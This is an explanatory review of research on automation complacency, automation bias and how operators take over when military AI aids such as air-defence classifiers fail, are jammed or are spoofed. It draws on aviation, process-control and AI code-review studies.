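# Automation complacency and degraded-mode operation: how people perform when military AI fails or is jammed

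## What do automation complacency and degraded mode mean?

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant, so that people miss its failures or catch them late. Engineers say a system is in degraded mode when it still works but some of its functions, data or links are missing or unreliable. Armed forces have reason to study the two together because enemies will try to jam or deceive the AI that sorts their sensor data and recommends actions, and the people who then have to carry on will be used to relying on it. Much of the best evidence comes from older automation, such as autopilots, ships' navigation systems and industrial control rooms.

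Suppose an air-defence operator works with an AI classifier, software that marks each object on the radar screen as friendly, hostile or unknown. Its marks have been right all week. On Saturday night it marks an attack drone as a friendly light aircraft. An hour later, all the marks disappear from the screen.

If the operator became complacent, he did so before Saturday. On Monday he compared every mark with the object's speed, height and transponder reply (the coded radio answer by which an aircraft identifies itself). By Friday he was comparing one in ten. Checking less isn't necessarily a fault, since nobody can check everything and a reliable machine needs fewer checks than a poor one. It becomes complacency when the operator checks less than the stakes require, which is much easier to judge after an accident than before it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita,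 2024) gives a civilian example. Shortly before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot driving software, in 2016, the company's then president wrote that he had missed exits while using it because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

Automation bias occurs when the operator does look but gives the machine's output more weight than it deserves in making a decision. For example, he may notice on Saturday that the "light aircraft" is flying faster than light aircraft can, and accept the mark anyway. Kahn and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include the drop in vigilance. The narrower use is more practical, because a rule that makes operators look more often doesn't help one who looks and then defers to the machine. The British Post Office scandal, which they also describe, was largely a matter of deferring. A faulty accounting system, with no AI in it, led to the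 wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Despite substantial evidence against the software, people found it easier to believe that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft.

Two kinds of error can result. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the drone is marked as friendly, no alarm sounds, and the operator leaves it alone. A commission error is acting on the machine's wrong advice, such as firing on a returning friendly jet because the classifier marked it as hostile. An investigator cannot tell from an omission error alone whether complacency or bias caused it, and would need to know whether the operator looked at the other readings.

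People can also trust a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) use that term for rejecting a machine's advice when it is at least as good as one's own judgement. They attribute it to people forgiving their own mistakes more readily than a machine's. A driver who leaves his usual route to avoid traffic and arrives twenty minutes late will probably shrug it off if the detour was his own idea. If a satnav suggested it, he may be reluctant to use the satnav that way again. The air-defence operator would show the same aversion if he ignored the classifier for a month after Saturday's mistake while it was still identifying aircraft better than he could. But after a suspected enemy deception, he may have no way of finding out how good the classifier still is, and so whether his distrust is aversion or good sense.

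Situation awareness is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory primer on air-defence command, takes this definition from the engineer Mica Endsley. For example, the operator might know that something low and fast is to the north, that it is probably a drone, and that it will reach the fuel depot in four minutes. He can lack this awareness without being complacent or biased, simply because the classifier did the analysis for him.

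Then the marks vanish, and he has to sort twenty objects by himself. Researchers call the quality of his work from then on return-to-manual performance. If he works more slowly or less well than someone who had been sorting by hand all evening, he shows the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people perform worse at a task they take over after only monitoring it.

### From operator to supervisor

Air-defence operators gradually went from controlling engagements to supervising a computer that controlled them. Hawley and colleagues describe earlier gun crews who found aircraft by eye and ear and fired at whatever threatened them. By the 1970s, an Army computer system called Missile Minder was recommending which unit should engage which threat. The Patriot missile system, which entered service in the early 1980s, moved some of that decision logic into the weapon.

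The engineer Thomas Sheridan called this arrangement supervisory control. People set the goals and give instructions to a computer, which runs the process from moment to moment through its own sensors and machinery. The idea grew out of spaceflight. Radio signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so controllers on the ground could not steer it in real time, and a computer on board had to make some of the decisions. In systems on Earth, too, the supervisor sees the world through what the computer displays and acts on it through the commands the computer accepts.

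Sheridan listed five tasks that remain for the human: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from experience. Intervention depends heavily on learning. The operator builds a mental model of how the process responds from experience, and uses it to predict situations he has not met before. Hawley and colleagues grouped the problems of supervisory control into two categories, loss of situation awareness and decay of skill, and both weaken the operator's ability to intervene.

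How much the human still does depends on which parts of the job the machine has. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 a division into four stages, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, sets out in a paper on aviation:

1. Gathering information. In air defence, software picks aircraft out of the radar returns and discards birds and clutter.
2. Analysing it. The hypothetical classifier belongs here, since it states what each object is.
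3. Choosing an action. Software recommends which object to engage, and with which missile.
4. Carrying the action out. The system launches.

A decision-support system is software that stops at the second or third stage. It analyses data and recommends an assessment or action to a person, who decides.

Within each stage, the machine can do more or less. MITRE also reports a 1995 scale by Endsley and Kiris with five levels. At the lowest level, the human decides and acts alone. At the second, the system makes suggestions. At the third, the system decides and acts if the human agrees, and at the fourth it acts unless the human vetoes. At the highest level, the human does nothing. The difference between agreeing and vetoing matters in an engagement that lasts seconds, because if the operator is distracted, a system that needs agreement holds fire, while one that acts unless vetoed launches the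 missile.

Degree of automation combines the two ideas. It is how much of a task the machine does, and it rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage. The concept can only rank systems, not measure how far apart they are. A system that both classifies and recommends has a higher degree of automation than one that only classifies, but there is no agreed way to rank a system that analyses everything by itself against one that analyses little and suggests an action. Experimenters have tested whether a higher degree makes the consequences of failure worse. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with their fellow researcher Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing, including this framework, may not describe how operators behave in complex real systems. The four stages are a good way to describe what a machine does, but a weaker basis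 for predicting what a crew will do.

### Failure as the operator sees it

An AI aid can fail for many technical reasons, most of which the operator cannot see. Failures fall into three kinds based on what the operator can see, and he has a different task in each.

Sometimes the operator loses the aid completely because the computer crashes, the enemy cuts the link to the data centre that runs the model, or a commander or supplier withdraws the software. Jamming, which drowns out a radio signal, can have the same effect on any aid that needs the signal. The operator knows at once that the aid is gone and must take over. To do that, he needs a fallback, meaning the simpler equipment, procedure or manual method that stands in for the main system, and he must still be able to use it.

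In a silent failure, the system gives no alarm and its wrong output looks normal. The cause may be spoofing, in which an enemy sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as true. Someone may also have poisoned the model's training data by planting examples that train it to make errors. Silent failures can happen without enemy action too, such as when the system encounters a new type of drone unlike anything in its training data. Operators can't use a fallback, however well they have practised it, until they notice that something is wrong, and complacency and automation bias make them less likely to notice.

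The aid may also fail only in part. For example, the classifier may still mark objects that the battery's own radar can see but have lost the data from neighbouring batteries, or it may still recognise jets but have become unreliable on small drones. The operator must then judge which marks he can still trust, because abandoning the aid would discard correct marks and using it as before would mean accepting wrong ones. This is probably the hardest of the tasks to write a drill for, because the right response depends on the fault.

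The stage at which the system fails also matters. An operator can at least see and question a wrong mark that the classifier puts on a drone. But if the software that gathers information discards the drone as a bird, nothing appears on the screen, and even a diligent operator has no reason to look there unless another source prompts him.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines why a capable person might do badly at these tasks. The field still treats this short paper as its starting point. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued from what psychologists already knew about skill, memory and attention, and reported no new experiment.

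The designer of an automated system thinks of operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks seldom make a coherent job, and they include handling abnormal situations, which are the hardest. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill, which fades without use, especially fine control of timing and force. An operator who was once expert but has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner. He overcorrects, the process oscillates around its target, and he cannot tell whether the original fault or his own corrections are causing the oscillation. Because he takes over when something has already gone wrong, he needs more skill than usual and can handle less extra work.

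The operator also needs to understand the process well enough to invent a response to a situation nobody foresaw. Bainbridge argued that people readily recall only what they use often, and that they gain this sort of knowledge by acting and seeing the result, so they mostly don't retain classroom teaching without practice. She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that the plant depended on skills their successors would lack. The same could happen in a battery whose youngest operators have never identified an aircraft without the classifier.

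Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs time to build a picture of the current situation. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been watching for hours and must act at once has very little information to act on.

Bainbridge did not think the operator could just watch more carefully, because people cannot hold their attention for long on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm therefore has to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic problem is that the operator cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the company installed it to decide faster and weigh more factors than a person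 can. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and that judgement is doubtful if human judgement was too poor for the job in the first place.

Bainbridge also anticipated silent failures. A sudden complete breakdown is fairly easy to spot, but an automatic controller that keeps correcting for a growing fault hides the trend until it is too late to recover the process. She concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Many current AI systems don't meet that standard. A classifier given an unfamiliar object, for example, will often return an ordinary-looking label. Bainbridge also wanted operators to be able to follow a computer's methods and pace wherever they had to monitor the details of its decisions, but a classifier may offer no chain of reasoning to inspect.

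Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, found that the problems were still unresolved after more than three decades of research and accident investigations. Strauch, formerly of the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited the original by late 2016. That count indicates the original's influence, but the size of each effect has to be measured separately.

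Automation that does better on almost every day may be worth having even if people cope badly on the remaining days. Hawley and colleagues, despite their warnings, hold that modern air defence is too fast and complex to run without automated help. But the trade-off is different in war than in a chemical plant. Plant failures happen more or less by chance, and some plants can shut down safely while the staff think. An enemy can choose when to cause a failure, and will prefer a time when the battery is under attack and cannot stop. A good peacetime record is therefore a poor guide to how often the crew will have to manage alone. Reliable automation also deprives the crew of practice, which is why Bainbridge suspected that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest spending on training.

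## Why do operators miss the failures of a machine that usually works?

Bainbridge argued that people cannot keep their attention on a machine that hardly ever goes wrong, but she did not measure how much they miss. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using two experiments with 40 people and a flight simulation on a personal computer. In the first experiment, each person worked through four 30-minute sessions, manually keeping a moving marker on target and managing the fuel while also backing up an automatic engine monitor that caught some malfunctions and missed others.

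In one experiment, an automated monitor caught a constant share of malfunctions for some people and switched between a low share and a high one every ten minutes for others. People with the constant monitor noticed 33% of its failures, while people with the variable one noticed 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. Some of the constant monitors consistently performed poorly, so high reliability cannot be the whole explanation. People seem to check a machine less once it becomes predictable, which could happen with a mediocre classifier as well as a good one.

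In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people caught nearly every failure whether or not the automated monitor's reliability was constant, so the failures were easy enough to see. People missed them when they had other tasks, like an air-defence operator who also has to answer the radio and talk to neighbouring batteries.

In *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of this research, Valerie Gawron of MITRE (2019) reports that people detected 70% of engine malfunctions by hand but fewer than 40% with the automation. Despite that large drop, a crew can still do better with the monitor than without it. Suppose the monitor catches 90 of 100 malfunctions and the person catches four of the ten it misses. Together they catch 94, against 70 by hand. If an enemy degrades the monitor until it catches only 40, and the person still finds four in ten of the rest, together they catch 64 and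 the person would do better with the monitor switched off. On these figures, the monitor has to catch at least half the malfunctions to be worth having.

The monitor in the 1993 experiment failed repeatedly, whereas a good military classifier might go wrong once a month. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, gave people just one failure to find. When they also had the other jobs to do, only about half noticed it. De Waard and colleagues (1999) found much the same in a driving simulator, where 20 people rode in a car that controlled its own speed and distance from other traffic. When the system failed and the driver had to take over the speed control to avoid getting dangerously close to another vehicle, half did not respond at all. With only 20 participants, the exact share means little, but many people clearly miss or fail to respond to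 a single failure.

Whether operators notice a failure also depends on how it looks. In a 1968 simulator study by Vreuls and colleagues, which Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it made the aircraft drift. A caution light reduced the misses. In a later study by Beringer and Harris, pilots responded within five seconds when the autopilot rolled the aircraft sharply, but took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes when the instrument showing the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly. The failure of a spoofed or poisoned classifier would look more like the slow drift.

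### A study that found no complacency

Not every early experiment found the effect. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, had 40 students watch a simulated radar screen for two hours. The screen showed 16 aircraft on two flight paths, and the students had to spot any two at the same altitude on the same path. Half the students had a computer aid that announced such pairs. The aid missed two pairs, one early in the session and one near the end.

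The aided students found 35 of these 40 pairs and the unaided students found 36, although Thackray and Touchstone had expected the aided students to miss more. They suggested that the aided students had worked hard at being a backup because they had been instructed that it was an important part of the task. They also warned that two hours is short, and that only long studies in realistic conditions could settle the question.

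Another explanation, probably a better one, is that the students had only one display to watch and no competing task. In their 1993 experiments, Parasuraman and colleagues also found almost no misses under those conditions.

Even so, the aided students took longer to find the first pair the aid missed, averaging 28.2 seconds against 14.1 for the unaided students. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers about 3.5 kilometres in the extra 14.1 seconds. By the last missed pair the gap had almost closed, with the aided students averaging 26.0 seconds and the unaided students 23.9, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. Every aided student had also caught the first miss, so by then they all knew from experience that the aid could fail.

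### Attention goes to other work

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The operator shifts his attention to the manual tasks because the automated one seems to need less of it. He may be working as hard as ever, so a supervisor who equates complacency with idleness may miss it.

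Pilots' reports fit this account. *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a companion review (Gawron, 2019), describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents that American aircrew reported between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common error in situation awareness, and the most common reason for it was distraction by another task. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason. The standard example is the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami. The crew were busy with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the aircraft was descending.

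This account also helps explain why older studies disagree about whether people detect failures better when steering by hand or only watching. Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The pilots caught every failure in a direction of movement that the autopilot controlled, but missed some in the direction they were flying by hand. Kessel and Wickens, using a simpler tracking task, repeatedly found that people were slower to detect failures when they only watched. Rouse suggested in 1981 that steering by hand helps people notice a fault if they can feel it through the controls and have attention to spare, but otherwise just uses up attention. So automating one job can improve the monitoring of another, provided that the crew doesn't receive a third job to fill the time saved.

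Some of the evidence fits less well. De Waard's drivers showed less bodily arousal with the automation and reported less mental effort, which seems more like disengagement than attention to other tasks. Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave 40 students a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation and then a version of the three-job simulation. Students who scored high on "complacency potential" did worse at monitoring, as expected. But they also did worse at tracking, which should have improved if they had shifted their attention to it from monitoring. Complacency scores also correlated closely with scores for proneness to boredom and everyday absent-mindedness. The questionnaire may largely identify people who are easily distracted, and it would be a poor basis for choosing operators.

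Experience may help somewhat. In the research that Gawron reviewed, pilots detected fewer than 60% of the automation's failures, and other participants detected fewer than 40%. In another experiment, by Riley, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. That makes sense if attention is the cause, because practice without failures gives operators more reason to think the machine can run unwatched, while practice that includes failures does not.

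They reached similar conclusions about automation bias. It affects experts and novices, teams and individuals, and they found that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. A second operator who sees the same mark on the same screen may therefore add less protection than a commander hopes.

### When a check is worth making

A simple calculation shows when an operator can reasonably leave a mark unchecked. Let *f* be the probability that the machine is wrong about an object, *C* the cost of missing the error and *k* the cost of a check. Assume for now that a check always finds the error. Checking then pays when

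*f* × *C* > *k*.

Suppose a classifier is wrong about one object in 1,000, and missing an error is as bad as having to make 500 checks. Checking 1,000 objects would catch one error on average, which isn't worth the effort, so the operator should leave the classifier's marks alone. If an enemy finds a way to fool the classifier once in 100 objects, the same 1,000 checks would catch ten errors, and missing those would be as bad as making 5,000 checks. The operator should then check every mark. Checking becomes worthwhile when the error rate rises above one in 500.

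| | Errors per 1,000 objects | Cost of checking nothing | Cost of checking everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Under attack | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

An operator who checks nothing in peacetime is therefore doing the right thing, but once the attack begins, the expected loss from that habit is five times the loss from checking. The screen does not show that *f* has changed. If he still checks one mark in ten, as the air-defence operator did by Friday, and one mark in 100 is wrong, an average of 1,000 marks will pass before a check turns up an error. By then he will have let about nine other errors through, and he could have learned of them sooner only from the damage they caused.

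Two of the assumptions make checking look more worthwhile than it is. The first is that checks always find the error. If they find only a fraction *d* of errors, checking is worthwhile when *d* × *f* × *C* exceeds *k*. In the attack above, checks would have to find more than one error in five to be worth making. The second is that *k* stays the same in battle, when the operator has more objects to check and less time. If *k* rises from 1 to 6, he should go back to accepting the marks, although the classifier is now ten times worse than in peacetime. An enemy who can both fool the classifier and crowd the screen causes more errors and also makes checking for them less worthwhile.

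The harm from a miss also varies from object to object. If it is 5,000 instead of 500, as it might be for an aircraft marked "friendly" that is heading straight for the fuel depot, checking is worthwhile even at the peacetime error rate. A fixed rule such as checking one mark in ten does not account for this.

### Does the word blame the operator?

Some researchers would like to drop the word "complacency" altogether. In *Human Factors and Folk Models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) used it as their main example of a folk model, a common-sense label that passes for an explanation. They argued that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the behaviour into measurable parts, that nobody can prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. After an accident, an investigator sees that the crew missed something, calls them complacent, and then gives complacency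 as the reason they missed it.

Gawron quotes the definition in the American database of pilots' incident reports, which describes complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption" that all is well. This definition is weak because an investigator can hardly observe self-satisfaction, and the assumption usually looks unjustified only once it has turned out to be false.

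Moray and Inagaki (2000) made a more technical objection. An operator with several things to watch has to sample them in turn, and even the best possible sampling will miss some signals. A miss therefore doesn't show complacency unless someone has first worked out how often the operator should have looked. In the peacetime calculation above, which is an extreme case, the best policy is to check nothing, so an operator who follows it misses every failure without being complacent. *Complacency*, a page by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's conclusion that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

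The experiments answer part of this. Parasuraman and colleagues gave people the same jobs, varied how consistent the monitor's reliability was, and counted the failures each group caught, rather than inferring an attitude from an accident. The idea can also be disproved, since Thackray and Touchstone predicted that an aid would make people miss more and found that it didn't.

But a difference between two groups doesn't show which of them was checking the automation at the right rate. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best sampling strategy for a flight simulation with one automated task and applies the model to earlier data. Monitoring was more costly among people with constant, highly reliable automation than in the other conditions, which supports the charge of complacency. In that model, though, the best strategy is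 the same however reliable the automation is, while in the checking rule above it depends on reliability. Whether an operator is judged complacent can therefore depend on how the analyst sets up the costs, which is roughly what worried Moray and Inagaki.

Complacency is a reasonable name for a measured drop in checking relative to a stated standard, but it is a poor finding for an accident report because it doesn't identify what to change. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) restates the older view from systems engineering that human error is better understood as a symptom of the system's design than as a property of the person. The 1993 results support this view because the researchers raised or lowered the number of misses by changing the machine and the workload, while recruiting the same kind of people.

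### Studies with present AI

The recent studies are mostly about programmers who oversee AI coding agents, which write and change software by themselves. These studies are less direct evidence on this question because they do not repeat the 1993 comparison between a machine with constant reliability and one with variable reliability.

The largest study of real work, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 people over seven months as they made 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. They approved 27.9% of the submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Approval of human programmers' code in the same projects went down over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also reports a steady change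 in reviewers' behaviour, which did not show up as poorer language in their comments.

The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the code. They think habit is the likelier cause, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting just as closely. That argument is weak because, by the checking rule, a reviewer who correctly believes that errors have become rarer should inspect less, and better code also leaves less to comment on. Their stronger evidence is that a reviewer's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. If better agents were the whole cause, the date should have mattered more.

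In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted errors in code, so they knew which ones people had missed. Each of 36 participants used a coding agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they resolved just 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at four or five out of five.

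The cause is probably different from that of the 1993 result, though the two look similar. Participants had one task at a time, and Parasuraman and colleagues found almost no misses under that condition. The agent was also unreliable, since its first version was wrong in four tasks out of six. The 1993 engine failures were easy to see for anyone who looked, but the silent defects took some working out, and participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they found them. Many participants seem to have taken a passed test as proof enough. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same shortcut among experienced developers. The study had no group working without the agent, so nobody can tell how many such defects the participants would have left in their own code.

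Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers resolved 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. These results would matter for a battery whose crews know the classifier well but have done little identification without it.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at how participants handled silent defects after an obvious failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 when the defect came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, an operator who has just noticed a classifier error may relax again after a few correct marks.

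How readily people defer to a machine may depend as much on their stake in the answer as on their skill. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers research on AI that gives reasons for its advice. Nine of the studies found automation bias and four did not. Several of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. Soldiers under attack have a strong stake in the answer, so these results may overstate how readily they would defer, though they are also likely to be busier than the experts in those studies.

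Unlike the engine monitor, present AI can leave out something it is able to recognise. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) gave language models written X-ray cases that contained both a lung nodule and a second, life-threatening finding. The models nearly always reported the second finding when asked for all significant findings, but GPT-4o, an older model, mentioned it in only 8% of cases when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The gap varied widely between models, and one largely avoided it. Shin argues that such omissions and the operator's complacency can compound each other, although the experiments tested only the models.

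## How well do people take over when automation stops?

Even an operator who notices at once that the machine has stopped may do its work slowly or badly. Taking over requires noticing that something is wrong, diagnosing what has failed, regaining an understanding of the situation, and acting.

The hardest step in taking over depends on how the automation fails. When the air-defence operator loses every mark at once, the hardest step is rebuilding his picture of the twenty objects on his screen. When the automation fails silently, it is noticing the failure, and when only part of the automation fails, it is working out what is wrong.

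The steps also need different remedies. An alarm helps an operator notice sooner that the automation has stopped, but it doesn't help him if he can no longer identify aircraft by hand. Practice in identification helps him act, but he still won't know which of the twenty objects have been circling for ten minutes. Many experiments record only one overall time or score, so researchers can't tell which step made a takeover slow.

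In 1995, Endsley and Kiris published an early test of the later steps. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to reach a decision, and compared five levels of control, from the person deciding alone to the system deciding alone. Then the expert system failed and everyone had to decide unaided. People who had been using it took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with low situation awareness. The problem grew with the degree of automation, according to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

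Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. A person choosing a route has to compare the alternatives, but someone checking the system's choice only has to find it acceptable, and so doesn't know why the other routes were worse when the system stops. The harm they reported was a loss of speed, which matters much more when an operator has ten seconds to act than when there are minutes to spare.

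### Diagnosis and control in a simulated space capsule

Manzey and colleagues measured diagnosis and action separately. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. Nine kinds of fault could occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies. When one did, the student had to identify it, order the right repair, and control the affected supply by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Students also had two side tasks, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute.

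There were four groups of 14. One group worked without help throughout. The others each had a different aid:

- The diagnosing aid named the fault.
- The recommending aid also listed what to do about it.
- The acting aid also did it, once the student had confirmed.

Everyone worked by hand for the first 40-minute block. The aids helped during the next three blocks, and in the fifth everyone worked by hand again.

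With the aids, correct diagnoses rose from between 81% and 86% to about 100%, while the unaided group reached only 91%. Students with the acting aid ordered the right repair fastest, after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with about 28 seconds with either of the other aids. They also kept the oxygen level closest to its target. It was out of range for 103 seconds, compared with 138 with the recommending aid and 143 with the diagnosing aid.

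After the aids were removed, all three groups diagnosed as accurately as in the first block, and faster. But students who had used the diagnosing or recommending aid had become much better at controlling the oxygen supply since the first block, while those who had used the acting aid had become slightly worse. The acting-aid group had missed most of the practice the others got. Manzey and colleagues called the evidence weak, and the difference was statistically significant only when they combined the diagnosing and recommending groups.

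Nobody in that test had to notice a failure or deal with a fault already under way, because the aid was absent after a break. The experiment therefore shows what happens to a skill over a few hours, and probably understates the trouble an operator would have if the aid stopped in the middle of an attack.

Manzey and colleagues also tested a silent failure. Near the end of the last aided block, the aid gave one wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly. The type of aid made no significant difference to how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the acting aid had impaired manual control.

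Of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on those readings than when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked without taking in what they saw. In a second experiment, with 88 students, they stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what each student had seen. The results suggested that some students who made the error checked too little, some saw the contradiction but discounted it, and some looked at the readings without taking them in. A record that an operator opened the right displays is therefore poor evidence that he checked the machine.

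### The lumberjack effect

Researchers call the general pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation improves performance while the machine works and makes it worse when the machine fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, base the claim on their 2014 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of 18 earlier experiments. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

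Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. The researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They then ranked them by how well people performed, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They used ranks because few of the original papers reported how large their effects were.

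To compare the two rankings, they calculated Kendall's tau. This takes every possible pair of conditions and asks whether the more automated one also gave the better result. With no ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ all pairs.

A tau of +1 means that more automation always went with better results, and −1 that it always went with worse ones. The three aids in the space-capsule experiment make three pairs. After the aids were removed, people's manual performance tied for the diagnosing and recommending aids and was worse for the acting aid. More automation therefore went with worse results in two pairs and with better results in none. Correcting for the tie changes the divisor from 3 to √(3 × 2), so tau is −2 ÷ 2.45, or −0.82.

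The averages across experiments were as follows.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |

Tau measures how consistently the order holds, not how much performance drops. An average of −0.34 could come from half-second delays or from people failing the task altogether.

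The evidence for harm is also thinner than the evidence for the benefit. Only nine experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Five found that more automation made it worse, three found essentially no relation, and one found a weak relation in the opposite direction. The reported probability of getting such an average by chance was about 3%, but this came from a test for a decline only. A test for change in either direction would give about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold. However, treating every non-significant difference as a tie may have hidden real losses in small experiments.

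The figure for situation awareness is even harder to interpret because some experimenters asked people what was happening, while others inferred poor awareness from errors such as following wrong advice. Slides from a NASA lecture link the greater problems after failure to lost awareness, and recommend automation that lets the operator see how it works. The 2014 meta-analysis found no sign that better displays reduced the losses, but it included too few experiments to test this properly.

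### Where the cost begins

The most practical claim in the 2014 meta-analysis is that people take over less well from automation that chooses actions than from automation that only analyses information. Six experiments compared the two, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return to manual. The researchers reasoned that people remember better what they have worked out for themselves, so someone who still chooses the action keeps a better grasp of the situation. Where failure is a serious concern, they advised designers to leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks.

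The −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured return to manual, both by Manzey's group, with results of −0.82 and −1. The −0.82 is the space-capsule result worked out above, where manual control suffered only with the aid that carried out the actions, not with the one that chose and recommended them. Another experiment, Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), also found return-to-manual problems mainly with aids that carried out actions. Control skills may therefore suffer mainly when an aid goes from recommending actions to carrying them out.

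There is more support for distinguishing between aids that inform and aids that recommend when the machine gives bad advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. One aid said whether the ice was on the wing or the tail, and another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues found much the same for command-and-control decisions, where wrong advice did most harm when the aid recommended one specific decision. But in the space capsule study, the type of aid made no significant difference to how many students followed the wrong diagnosis, so even this is not settled.

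*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) is closer to weapons work. In one condition, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot kept control of weapon release. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task in that condition than under full automation. The paper recommends leaving the final release to the pilot on performance grounds alone, but these results don't show how well pilots would have managed if the computer had failed.

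How the system asks for approval may matter too. An earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, also on simulated life support, compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People did better on returning to manual work after using the veto aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But that aid gave them a fixed interval to check them, and Manzey and colleagues warn that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret. An air-defence system could provide such an interval only when there was enough time.

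### Does it hold for professional crews?

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, used expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator. The two researchers were already sceptical of level of automation modelling, having given a talk two years earlier called *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling: Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment*.

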